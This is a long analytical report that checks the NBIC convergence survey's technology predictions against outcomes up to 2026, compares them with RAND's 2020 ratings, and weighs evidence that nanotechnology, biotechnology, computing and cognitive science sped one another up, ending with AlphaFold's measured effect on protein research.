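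The nearest thing to the predicted warning system is BioWatch, which has sampled the air of American cities for dangerous germs since 2003. Staff have to take its filters to a laboratory, so a result can take more than a day. By 2014 the network had produced more than a hundred alerts, none of them caused by an attack.

The AI adviser arrived slightly earlier than predicted. Bainbridge had a particular interest in this prediction because he wrote a chapter about such an adviser for the same book. The survey describes a "highly personalized computer database system". From late 2022, people instead got a general model trained on a huge amount of other people's writing, which can then use what a user tells it.

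The panel expected advisers that understood emotions by 2025, but did not expect scientists to describe human feelings and beliefs as well-defined computations until 2070. That order has been right so far, since chatbots can discuss a person's feelings usefully although cognitive science has no agreed theory of feelings. Bainbridge and Roco had called cognitive science the least mature of the four fields and thought this gave it very great promise, but chatbots owe much more to data and chips than to cognitive science.

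### Predictions with later dates

The remaining predictions have medians from 2030 to 2085, so none of them can be late yet. Some have already come true.

| Median | Prediction | State in late 2026 | Timing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Broadband links between brains and machines transform work and control cars | Trials with small numbers of patients | Probably late |
| 2035 | 3D printers make parts and other goods on demand | Established in several industries | About 15 years early |
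| 2035 | Sequencing each person's genome is affordable | Under $1,000 since 2014 or 2019 | 16 to 21 years early |
| 2035 | People "fully understand" genetic differences in human performance | No | Far off |
| 2050 | A complete map of the connections in the human brain | Complete for a fruit fly | Open |
| 2050 | Nanorobots perform surgery deep in the body | Related devices tested in animals | Open |
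| 2085 | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | AI matches or beats skilled people at much mental work | Disputed |

Brain implants have improved a great deal for people who have lost movement or speech. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman with a paralysing disease communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The implant decoded her attempts to move her mouth, a different method from the two Nordmann had distinguished, spelling by concentration and reading thoughts directly. Drivers and factory workers who can already use their hands would have to accept brain surgery for a small gain, so the predicted change to ordinary work by 2030 is very unlikely.

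3D printing spread much sooner than the panel expected. Manufacturers print most hearing-aid shells, and GE has printed tens of thousands of fuel nozzles for jet engines. The technology spread partly because a basic patent on printing with melted plastic expired in 2009, after which small firms sold cheap machines to hobbyists.

The brain map depends on microscopes and computing. In 2024 researchers published the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. Another group mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, producing 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, so imaging all of it at the same resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes. The panel's date leaves 24 years for storage, microscopes and software to improve enough.

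Surgical nanorobots have made less visible progress. In 2018 researchers injected mice with folded DNA devices that opened inside tumours and released an agent to clot the tumours' blood supply. These devices are much closer to targeted drug delivery than to a machine that a surgeon could direct.

### One sentence, two predictions

The survey's one-sentence genome prediction was that sequencing everyone would become technically and economically possible, "so we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance". The "so" implies that cheap sequencing would produce this understanding by itself.

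The first half was too cautious by about two decades. At the current price of $200, sequencing all 340 million Americans would cost about $68 billion, a little over 1% of annual US health care spending. So a rich country could afford it even if "each unique individual" is read strictly.

The second half of the prediction has also fallen short of "fully". Height is the best case, because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. In 2022 geneticists combined data from 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 variants linked to height, which accounted for about 40% of the variation among people of European descent and much less among others. Years of schooling is closer to the kind of performance the survey covered, and a study of three million people produced a score that predicted only 12–16% of the variation in it.

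The panel was therefore too pessimistic about the instrument and too optimistic about what it would explain.

Another prediction was that control over the genes of people, animals and crops would bring great benefits by 2030, and that "widespread consensus" on the ethical, legal and moral issues would form in the process. Scientists can already edit genes in all three, but that consensus has not formed.

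### Reading proteins as text

The genetics prediction has the best-documented history. Its example was "genetic research employing principles from natural language processing" (the methods computers use to handle human language). It goes back to a chapter that Judith Klein-Seetharaman, who studied proteins, and Raj Reddy, a computer scientist known for work on speech recognition, wrote for the 2002 NBIC report.

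Klein-Seetharaman and Reddy proposed to analyze proteins with the same statistics that language programs applied to texts. Those programs had captured much of the meaning of texts by counting which words occur together. A protein can also be written as a string of letters, because it is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. In September 2002 the two researchers and their partners won $9 million over five years from NSF, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *NSF Awards $9 Million to Researchers Using Language Technology Tools*, which compares groups of amino acids to syllables or words.

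On a loose reading, the prediction had already come true when it was made. Searls (2002), in *The language of genes*, wrote that linguistic metaphors had been part of molecular biology from the start, and that many techniques for analysing genes could be traced to linguistics even where biologists had developed them independently. In the 1990s biologists had also taken hidden Markov models, a statistical method, from speech recognition and used them to find genes and sort proteins into families.

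The project began roughly a year before the NBIC workshop, so the workshop did not prompt it either. By September 2002, Carnegie Mellon's team had been doing preliminary work for nearly two years. NSF funded the project through its general programme for information technology research, which announced more than 300 grants that year. Because the two scientists were describing work already under way, they had better evidence than most of the other contributors.

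The large advance came from a different kind of language program, the transformer, a neural network that researchers at Google designed for translation and published in 2017. *Protein Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that transformers then became the standard for protein models too. Developers usually train these models by hiding some letters in millions of protein sequences and having the model predict them.

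This exercise teaches the model something about a protein's shape. Two amino acids may be far apart on the chain but touch once the protein folds. If evolution changes one, it often changes the other to keep the fit. A model that has learned which positions affect each other can therefore predict a hidden letter better, and those links indicate how the chain folds. Researchers can then add a smaller network that turns this information into a three-dimensional structure. ESMFold does this with ESM-2, a model with 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

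Before ESMFold, the AI company DeepMind's AlphaFold was already predicting protein shapes well in 2020, the panel's median year. AlphaFold compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. It shares some network techniques with language models but is not one itself.

Since then the models have grown quickly. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists 98 billion parameters for ESM-3 and 100 billion for xTrimoPGLM, and describes the cost of computing as a serious problem for companies and universities. Developers have also trained models on DNA. One of the largest, Evo 2, came out in 2025 and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from many species. DNA is harder to learn from than proteins, because only 1–2% of the human genome codes for proteins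 and much of the rest can change with little effect.

Klein-Seetharaman and Reddy were therefore right about the result, and the panel was right about the date. The two researchers were only partly right about how it would happen. Tools from language technology did help biologists, as they expected, but the transformer had not been invented when they wrote, and the idea that proteins have something like words has played little part so far. Most protein models work with single letters, though researchers still look for better units, such as the machine-learned vocabulary of artificial amino acids in a paper cited by *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

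The difference came from cheap sequencing, which filled the databases, and chips fast enough to train models on them. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that performance in the ESM family improves as the models get larger, and that protein models often still seem undertrained after far more training than would suit a model of human language. According to the review, further growth should help substantially.

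Others doubt that size will keep helping with the tasks biologists care about. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis in which performance improved predictably with model size on only 39% of 46 tasks. The paper also found no comprehensive study of how the amount of data affects predictions of protein fitness (how well an altered protein does its job). This gap matters for medicine because one of the main uses of these models is predicting which mutations cause disease. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) draws on several earlier studies of predicting disease-causing mutations.

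Biologists are still borrowing methods from machine learning. The *HyPLM Technical Report* (November 2026) cites BERT, a well-known language model, and a study of image models with 22 billion parameters alongside earlier work on proteins. *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* (2013), a follow-up from the NBIC project, says that integration of the four fields since 2001 had come mostly through a "reactive approach", in which people responded to chances to collaborate. Protein models fit that description well, because people in machine learning saw a large collection of sequences and tried a method that had worked on text.

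The other half of the survey item predicted that research on culture would use principles from genetics. This was already happening too. In 2003 Russell Gray and Quentin Atkinson estimated the age of the Indo-European languages with methods biologists use to build family trees of species. Such work has become an established speciality, but it has not "revolutionized" the study of culture, as the survey predicted in both halves of the item.

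### Did information items really do better?

All five on-time items in the first table are mainly about gathering, sending or processing information. The four late ones concern soldiers' bodies, ageing, aircraft and tiny sensors. If the five successes were distributed at random among the nine items, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 126.

That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Flying an aircraft without a pilot is largely a problem of processing information, and if the aircraft item moves to the information group, the chance that all three items left in its original group would be late is 1 in 21. Anyone who sorts the items today knows which ones succeeded, which could bias the sorting. Choosing checkable items also favours devices, which are easier to check than changes in society.

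The predicted information technology devices arrived on time, but some of the harder-to-check predictions about their benefits did badly. The panel expected that by 2020 communication networks would protect themselves reliably, people of all abilities would learn faster, and the average person would have "vastly improved awareness" of the forces acting on their life. Networks now largely configure themselves, but break-ins are common, and there is no sign of the other two changes on anything like the predicted scale.

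DNA sequencers and 3D printers, both in the second table, are exceptions to the pattern in the other direction. They handle molecules and materials, yet both arrived early. A laboratory can check a sequencer against a known sample within days, and a factory can break a printed part to measure its strength, but nobody can test a treatment for ageing that way. The speed and safety of testing therefore explain the results better than a division between information and matter. They also fit Albright's finding that computing did best among the 1967 forecasts.

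*Convergence Platforms*, a chapter of the NBIC editors' 2013 follow-up, says one field may have a disproportionate effect for a time while basic research strengthens the others. If so, the predictions about the body are only slow to come true. The survey cannot rule this out, since 35 of its 76 dates are still in the future.

### RAND's ratings for 2020

A second list from the same period provides a check on the pattern. RAND assessed 56 applications of biotechnology, nanotechnology, materials and information technology for the US National Intelligence Council between June 2004 and August 2005, and published the assessment in 2006 as *The Global Technology Revolution 2020*.

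RAND gave each application two ratings. Technical feasibility was the likelihood that the application would be commercially possible by 2020, on a five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly feasible". Implementation feasibility covered nontechnical factors such as cost, demand and public opposition. The researchers based the ratings on laboratory progress, investment and their own judgement.

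| Application | NBIC median | RAND's technical rating for 2020 | What had happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information access anywhere | 2015 | Highly feasible | More than half the world was online |
| Wearable computers | 2015 | Uncertain | Common |
| Enhanced soldiers | 2015 | Unlikely | No |
| Military robots, including aircraft | 2020 | Uncertain | Remote control was normal, autonomy limited |
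| City sensors for chemical or biological attack | 2020 | Uncertain | Slow, with many false alerts |
| Brain implants | 2030 | Unlikely | A few patients in trials |
| Genetic screening or personal genomes | 2035 | Highly feasible | Genomes cost under $1,000 |
| On-demand manufacturing | 2035 | Feasible, at first for simple items | Established in some industries |

The rows don't match exactly. For example, screening for a few genes is easier than sequencing a whole genome, and doctors were already doing some of this screening in 2006. RAND was still closer than the NBIC panel on soldiers, genetics and manufacturing, but it was too cautious about wearable computers, which the panel dated correctly.

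RAND rated 21 of the 56 applications "uncertain", a rating that can hardly be wrong. It also described its results as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", so a strict scorer might leave them out. The ratings would be easier to check if RAND had attached a probability to each step on the scale.

RAND's clearer misses, like those among the NBIC predictions, came from being too hopeful about some biological applications. RAND rated transplanting animal organs into people as feasible by 2020, but surgeons first put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient in 2022. It also expected engineered tissue to help with a wide variety of medical problems by 2020, but doctors were using it for only a few, such as damaged skin and cartilage.

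RAND was too cautious about several information applications, including wearable computers and hands-free control of computers, which voice assistants had made ordinary by 2020. It gave its lowest overall score to the "robotic scientist", a robot that performs experiments. In 2009 researchers in Wales reported that their robot, Adam, had formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. By 2020 companies were selling time in laboratories where machines carried out customers' experiments.

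Quantum cryptography and immunotherapy are exceptions. RAND expected a large market by 2020 for quantum cryptography, an information technology that uses the physics of single particles to reveal eavesdropping, but it remained a specialist product. RAND rated immunotherapy, a biological technology that directs the immune system against disease, as uncertain, but doctors were using it widely against several cancers before 2020.

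Keeping the two ratings separate helped RAND with genetically modified crops. It judged them highly feasible but expected public opposition to slow their spread in some places. Farmers now grow them on a large scale in the Americas but hardly at all in Europe. The NBIC survey had no way to record that a technology works but many people reject it. For example, its panel had to give a single date for both gene control and ethical agreement.

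### Where another judge might disagree

By this report's scoring, five of the nine predictions that have come due came true on time, about what one would expect from unbiased median forecasts. A lenient judge could count seven by adding the predictions about soldiers and aircraft. Stimulants change a soldier's biochemistry, and in 2003 the US Air Force approved one, modafinil, to keep pilots awake, which would make the soldier prediction true before the survey took place. Demonstrations of autonomous flight could be enough for the aircraft prediction.

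A strict judge could reduce the score to two by holding the predictions to their full wording. About a quarter of people still have no internet access, so "anywhere in the world" fails. The wearables prediction covered "every person" and included chemical pollutants, which ordinary smartwatches do not detect. The cooperation prediction was for much more effective organisations, and nobody has shown that translation software produced them. Only the genetics and AI adviser predictions would still count, and the adviser would fail too if the judge required a machine to understand emotions and not just respond well to them.

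The survey's scores range from two to seven out of nine, so the survey doesn't show whether the panel as a whole was too hopeful. Two predictions failed whoever the judge is, because no sensor network gives error-free warning and nobody has made the human body generally resistant to ageing.

Whether the prediction about 3D printing has come true is also debatable. The prediction in the survey was "economical, local, on demand manufacture" of a wide range of goods. Factories print hearing aids and engine parts economically, and hobbyists print locally, but few people get ordinary household goods from a nearby printer. On a strict reading, the prediction has not yet come true and has nine years left.

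People would disagree most about the last item, machines equivalent to the human brain. The prediction was that the "computing power and scientific knowledge" to build them would exist by 2085. Most estimates of the brain's computing power fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so on these estimates the computing power arrived more than sixty years early.

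Whether the knowledge exists depends on what "functionally equivalent" means. If it means doing the mental work people do, AI systems already match or beat skilled people at much of it, including advanced mathematics and programming, though they still lag behind at much everyday physical work. If it means reproducing how the brain works, scientists are far from it, since they don't yet have a full wiring diagram of the human brain. The panel predicted that diagram for 2050, 35 years before the machines, which suggests they expected engineers to learn from the brain first.

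## Whether the four fields sped one another up, 2002 to 2020

The central claim of the NBIC report was that each of the four fields would advance faster because of the others. But most of the dated predictions were about devices, and a device can arrive on time whether or not the fields behind it helped each other.

Drug companies combined several fields without speeding up progress, so growing overlap does not by itself show that fields sped one another up.

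Overlap between fields shows up in the authors, references and subject codes of papers and patents. A fair test of whether it grew needs the same measure in at least two periods and a comparison with other fields. Testing whether progress sped up requires a long data series on something useful, such as the density of transistors on a chip, that starts well before the link between the fields formed. If the link helped, the growth rate should rise soon afterwards, and someone should be able to say what the other field supplied.

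### Signs of overlap

Michelson (2006), in *Measuring the Merger*, a chapter of the book that contained the NBIC survey, proposed five indicators of convergence:

| Indicator | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Government spending | Nearly $1 billion requested for the NNI in 2005, twice the 2001 level |
| University programmes | Bioinformatics (computing for biology) at universities in more than half of US states |
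| Alliances between companies | 30% of the companies in the Dow Jones index had nanotechnology partnerships |
| New skills inside companies | 63% of the same companies paid for nanotechnology research |
| Patents | 31% of 6,400 US nanotechnology patents in 2002 were in molecular biology or drugs |

The first four indicators measure money and organisation, so they mainly show that people expected convergence to be profitable. The Dow Jones index has only 30 companies, so the percentages represent 9 and 19 firms. One alliance that Michelson cites joined Hitachi's electronics business with a company that provided marketing and a sales force.

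The patent evidence comes closer to showing an effect. About 100 US patents in 1994 mentioned the atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip, and more than 600 did in 2003. Total US patents rose by only about two-thirds over the same period, so the instrument was spreading. Michelson warned that this did not by itself show convergence. The patent office also had no category for nanotechnology until October 2004, so anyone counting nanotechnology patents before then had to rely on keywords.

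Studies of research papers disagreed about how much nanotechnology mixed disciplines. Meyer and Persson, in *Nanotechnology-interdisciplinarity, patterns of collaboration and differences in application*, found that an exceptionally high share of papers crossed the boundaries between fields. *Nanotechnology innovation system* compared papers from three periods between 1990 and 2004 and reported a shift from separate disciplines towards mixed ones. But the philosopher Joachim Schummer looked at who wrote 600 papers in nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003, found no more mixing than in ordinary disciplines, and concluded that nanotechnology was a collection of largely unconnected fields.

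Porter and Youtie (2009), in *How interdisciplinary is nanotechnology?*, worked with a much larger set, about 508,000 papers from 1991 to mid-2008. For random samples of these, they calculated how widely each paper's references ranged over the subject categories of a big citation database:

Integration = 1 − Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of a paper's references that go to category i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of categories i and j, from 0 to 1. A paper that cites only one category scores 0. If a paper splits its references equally between two categories with a similarity of 0.2, it scores 0.4. If the similarity is 0.8, it scores 0.1, because the categories are closer.

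The average nanotechnology paper scored 0.64 in 2008, and the scores had been rising. The table gives the averages for other fields:

| Papers | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Atomic, molecular and chemical physics | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| The same field, nanotechnology papers only | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Biotechnology | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Neuroscience | 0.61 | 0.64 |
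| Experimental medicine | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Nanotechnology papers were therefore about as mixed as papers in neuroscience or medicine. In the one field where a direct comparison is possible, the score of nanotechnology papers rose by 0.05 in ten years, compared with 0.04 for the field as a whole. Most of the increase was part of a trend across science. The spread of nanotechnology papers across disciplines also hardly changed between 1991 and 2005.

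The result is compatible with Schummer's, because chemists can cite biologists without writing papers with them. Porter and Youtie found that 64% of the 2008 papers cited at least one biomedical source, though only 9% appeared in biomedical journals and about 3% in computer science journals. Only 152 of about 30,000 appeared in journals of cognitive science, which was also the corner of the NBIC tetrahedron where examples of links were missing in 2004. Porter and Youtie did not claim to know whether the fields inside nanotechnology were converging.

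### How funding distorts the counts

When a government announces money for nanotechnology, a chemist who has studied fine particles for twenty years has good reason to start calling them nanoparticles. Suppose chemists publish 10,000 papers a year on fine particles, and the share that use the word "nano" rises from 10% to 60%. A keyword search will find six times as many nanotechnology papers, although nobody has changed what they study. If biologists relabel their work as well, nanotechnology will also seem to spread into biology.

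Porter and Youtie include among their evidence for convergence a finding that use of the keyword "nanobiotechnology" was growing faster than use of the keywords for either parent field. This could mean that the fields were merging or that the word was becoming popular.

Funders' rules can also change the way people work. In 2001, NSF started a programme for nanotechnology teams that required at least three lead researchers on each project. A rule like that will produce more joint papers even if the collaborators contribute little to one another's thinking. Reference lists are harder to distort, since scientists mostly cite work they have used, but measures based on them depend on the database's categories. The database added a category called "Nanoscience & Nanotechnology" in 2008, and it took in 12.6% of that year's nanotechnology papers. The bias reverses when a label goes out of fashion,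 as "nano" did when companies dropped it from their names.

The usual patent measure, which counts how many patents carry the codes of two fields at once, has a further problem. According to *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025), fields with many patents dominate such measures, which confuses true convergence with size. If two fields each account for 5% of all codes and inventors combine codes at random, the pair will turn up in about 0.25% of combinations. If each field grows to 10%, the figure rises to 1%, so the link looks four times as strong even though inventors are still combining codes at random.

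Citations between patents carry more information, because they have a direction. If medical patents cite nanotechnology patents but not the reverse, knowledge is probably flowing one way. *Trajectory patterns of technology fusion* (2010) used networks of patent citations to study nanobiotechnology, and described the path by which technologies fuse as "yet unexplored". Citations can show where knowledge went, but not how much it sped up the field that received it. Pichler and colleagues set out to apply a harder test, which is whether growth in the cited fields predicts later growth in the citing one.

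### Was research getting faster?

The best-known evidence on the speed of research points the other way. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

Growth = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by about 7% a year.

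Crops show a similar pattern. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay on the dispute that followed, reports that US crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Although farmers had been planting genetically modified maize and soya since 1996, biotechnology did not noticeably raise the growth rate of yields in that period. Drug research, with its rising cost per new drug, fits the pattern too.

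Productivity growth also slowed across the whole economy. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, output per hour was about a fifth lower than it would have been at the earlier rate. The slowdown began just as the NBIC forecasts were supposed to start coming true.

Neither finding rules out that the fields sped one another up, because nobody knows how fast research would have slowed without help from other fields. Suppose better computers raised chip researchers' productivity by 2% a year. Without that help, the industry would have needed about 42 times as many researchers by 2014 instead of 18 times. Bloom and colleagues would have recorded the same 18-fold rise whether computers added 2% a year or nothing.

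National productivity growth is an even less sensitive measure. If coupling had raised growth by two percentage points in industries that make up 5% of the economy, it would have added only a tenth of a point to the national rate. A 1.5-point fall in that rate would hide the gain.

Researchers also disagree about whether research productivity fell at all. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research rose. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not explain declined. Asterisk uses seeds to show how this could happen. If scientists breed better varieties every year but farmers are slow to buy them, yields will stagnate even though the research is going well.

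A firm can get more patents from the same research by splitting one invention into several, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. That is reassuring, but a fashionable new word could also make a patent look like a breakthrough. An early patent that used "nano" heavily, for example, would meet both criteria.

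Even if Fort and colleagues are right, more patents per dollar would not show that the four fields caused the increase. Better management or easier patenting could have the same effect. But the steady growth rates do count against the strongest claims of mutual acceleration. In the two-field model, strong mutual acceleration raised growth from 4% a year to 20%. Growth in chip density and crop yields did not rise like that, so any coupling there was weak, or just large enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

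### Computing and sequencing

Individual links between fields can show what one did for another in a way that averages across the economy can't. The easiest link to trace is computing's help to DNA sequencing. Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, and a computer has to work out where each piece belongs. When the company Celera assembled a human genome in 2000, it needed some 20,000 hours of processor time to fit together about 27 million pieces.

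The DNA sequencing machines that arrived after 2007 produced far more pieces of DNA, and much shorter ones, and existing programs were too slow to process them. Bowtie, a program released in 2009, solved this with a 1994 method for compressing computer files, which rearranges a text so that a program can search it quickly without unpacking it. Bowtie could place more than 25 million pieces an hour on one processor, about 35 times as fast as a leading earlier program. An idea from computing had removed a bottleneck in biology, which is what the NBIC editors had in mind.

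Faster chips alone could not have produced the 900-fold fall in the cost of sequencing a genome in the four years after late 2007. At 35% a year, chip density rises only about 3.3-fold in that time. Computing mainly helped by keeping data analysis from delaying the rest of the work.

Biotechnology did little to speed up computing in return. Researchers have stored computer files in DNA, including 200 megabytes in a 2016 demonstration by Microsoft and the University of Washington, but by 2020 the method was still far too slow and expensive for ordinary use.

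Biology's dependence on software barely shows up in counts of overlap between the fields. Among Iranian papers on the four fields from 2001 to 2015, biology and information technology were one of the two most weakly connected pairs. Iran's papers may not be typical, but biologists anywhere can depend heavily on a program without writing papers with the people who made it.

### Disk drives and chips

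Nanoscale physics clearly sped up progress in disk drives, though before the NBIC report. In 1988 two groups, led by Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany, found that the electrical resistance of a stack of magnetic layers, each about a nanometre thick, changes sharply in a magnetic field. A sensor based on this effect can read much smaller magnetic spots on a disk. IBM tested thousands of combinations of layers and used the effect in a commercial drive in 1997.

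The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk had been growing by about 60% a year, then roughly doubled every year until about 2002. Five years of doubling gives a 32-fold increase, compared with about 10-fold at the old rate. This is a good example of coupling because the timing fits and the mechanism is known. But growth slowed to perhaps 40% a year in the following decade and less after that. One discovery sped up progress only temporarily, and the slowdown came in the years when convergence was supposed to take hold.

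Chips, which Roco counts as nanotechnology once their features are smaller than 100 nanometres, are a harder case. The question is whether the industry would have got there without the NNI, which began in 2001. A plan from before the NNI gives a useful baseline. The American chip industry published a roadmap in 1994 with a date for each new generation. The table compares it with Intel's first production:

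| Chip generation | Roadmap of 1994 | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |
| 100 nm (in practice 90 nm) | 2007 | 2003 |
| 70 nm (in practice 65 nm) | 2010 | 2005 |

The chip industry beat its roadmap by a growing margin, but it was already two years ahead before the NNI started. Intel brought out a new generation every two years both before and after 2001. There is no sign that the programme changed the pace, and chipmakers would very probably have passed 100 nanometres without it.

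The later steps also drew on older research. In 2007 Intel began using a hafnium-based insulator, which it deposited one layer of atoms at a time. A Finnish engineer, Tuomo Suntola, had developed that technique in the 1970s for display screens. The raised, fin-shaped transistors that Intel introduced in 2011 go back to work at Berkeley in the late 1990s, which the US Defense Department funded. The industry therefore relied on public research, but mostly on research that the NNI did not start.

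The more novel parts of nanotechnology had less effect. In 2005 American chip companies started a research programme, with NSF as a partner, to find a new kind of switch that could replace the transistor by about 2020. Chips in 2020 still used silicon transistors. Researchers at MIT built a working processor from carbon nanotubes in 2019, but it had about 14,000 transistors, while commercial chips had billions.

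Defenders of the NNI can reply that it trained many of the engineers whom chipmakers later hired, and that the smallest chips of the 2010s would have come later without them. This is plausible, and a count of where NNI-funded students went to work would help test it. Defenders would still have to explain why the gaps between Intel's chip generations grew in the 2010s, with its 10-nanometre chips arriving years late.

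Chipmaking also helped nanotechnology. Nanoscale researchers make many of their samples with methods that chipmakers developed, and the tips of their atomic force microscopes are usually etched silicon. These microscopes in turn became standard instruments for checking chips, but the constant growth in chip density gives no reason to think that this feedback added much.

### Neuroscience and AI

AI did most of its borrowing from neuroscience before 2002. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified nerve cells in 1943. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with units of both kinds in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group trained a related one to read handwritten digits in 1989.

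Networks of this type transformed image recognition only in 2012, about fifty years after the brain research that inspired their design. The advance had to wait until researchers had fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled pictures.

AI also helped neuroscience. In 1997 neuroscientists reported that cells releasing the brain chemical dopamine behave much like the error signal in a family of learning programs. In 2014 researchers at MIT found that the better an artificial network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of cells in monkeys' visual areas. By 2018 laboratories were using AI to trace nerve fibres in microscope images and to follow animals' movements on video.

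There is little sign that this improved neuroscience had made AI better in turn by 2020. DeepMind's game-playing program of 2015 learned by replaying its past experience. Its designers compared this to what the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, seems to do, but a computer scientist had proposed the method in the early 1990s. The transformer, the most important new AI design of the period, came out of work on machine translation.

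The Human Brain Project was a deliberate attempt to make brain research and computing speed each other up. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in 2009 that a detailed computer model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Simulating the brain was meant to help doctors understand its diseases and engineers build computers that work like it, and those computers would make better simulations possible.

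Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature, because nobody knew enough about the brain to say what the model should contain. In 2014 hundreds of them threatened a boycott in an open letter. After a mediator's report, the project changed its management and moved away from a full simulation towards shared tools and data.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, after spending about €600 million. The largest detailed model from Markram's laboratory in those years, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons in a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many.

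The project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data service for researchers and two kinds of brain-like computer. One of these computers, in Manchester, had a million processor cores by 2018. The project did reasonably well against its revised aims. But it failed as a test of whether the fields would speed one another up, because the simulation that was supposed to drive the other parts was never built. Meanwhile, AI developers made rapid progress using ordinary graphics chips and networks of units far simpler than real nerve cells.

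### Which loops closed

| Link | Help in one direction | Help in return | Result by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and sequencing | Programs that assemble and search genomes | Almost none | One-way |
| Nanoscale physics and disk drives | Sensitive reading heads from 1997 | Some industrial research on magnetic layers | Mostly one-way, and brief |
| Nanotechnology and chips | Microscopes, thin layers | Manufacturing methods, computers | Two-way, with no visible speeding up |
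| Neuroscience and AI | Network designs, mostly before 2002 | Image analysis, models of vision | Two-way over decades, not a working loop |
| Chips and chip-design software | Faster computers for designers | Designs too complex to draw by hand | Closed loop |

Only the last loop clearly closed, and it lies within information technology. It was running long before the NBIC report, since engineers were using computers to design chips by the 1970s. The loop did not make progress accelerate. Chip density grew at about the same rate for decades, and the industry needed far more researchers to sustain that rate.

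## AI and other fields since 2018: what has been measured

AI's coupling with other fields is easier to measure than nanotechnology's was, because a few AI tools each reached a whole field almost at once. Economists can compare people's work before and after a tool's release, or compare people who gained a lot from it with people who gained little. Most studies of this kind find a large gain at one stage of the work and a much smaller one in the final output.

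### Protein structures

In July 2021 DeepMind put hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures online for anyone to use. Solving one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, and laboratories had solved only about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines what happened next to these experiments, other protein research and drug discovery.

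After AlphaFold's release, experimenters kept adding structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at the same pace as before. More than 60% of the entries near the end of the study used data collected after the release, so the experimenters weren't just finishing old projects.

Researchers changed how they worked. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this shortcut on proteins with no similar solved structure. By the end of the study, the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the starting shapes for such proteins came from AlphaFold.

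Scientists have good reasons to keep experimenting. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, while a drug researcher may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Structural biologists who checked about 100 predictions found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists may also keep experimenting simply because they like the work they trained for.

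One study of AlphaFold's effect on other research covered 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold revealed little new about them. The number of papers on the remaining proteins rose by 15–40% relative to the number on this first group. Papers on the remaining proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that it caused the shift.

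A relative rise could reflect more research overall or a shift from one topic to another. Before AlphaFold, each protein with a solved structure attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one, so the solved 8% drew roughly half of all the papers. A 20% relative rise in papers on unsolved proteins would therefore mean that protein research as a whole grew by about a tenth if all the extra papers were additions, but not at all if scientists had only switched from solved proteins.

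Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards the newly revealed proteins in three years. They counted published laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. This is only weak evidence that there was no effect, because the results were noisy, only 1% of the proteins had any such tests, and drug companies often keep their tests secret.

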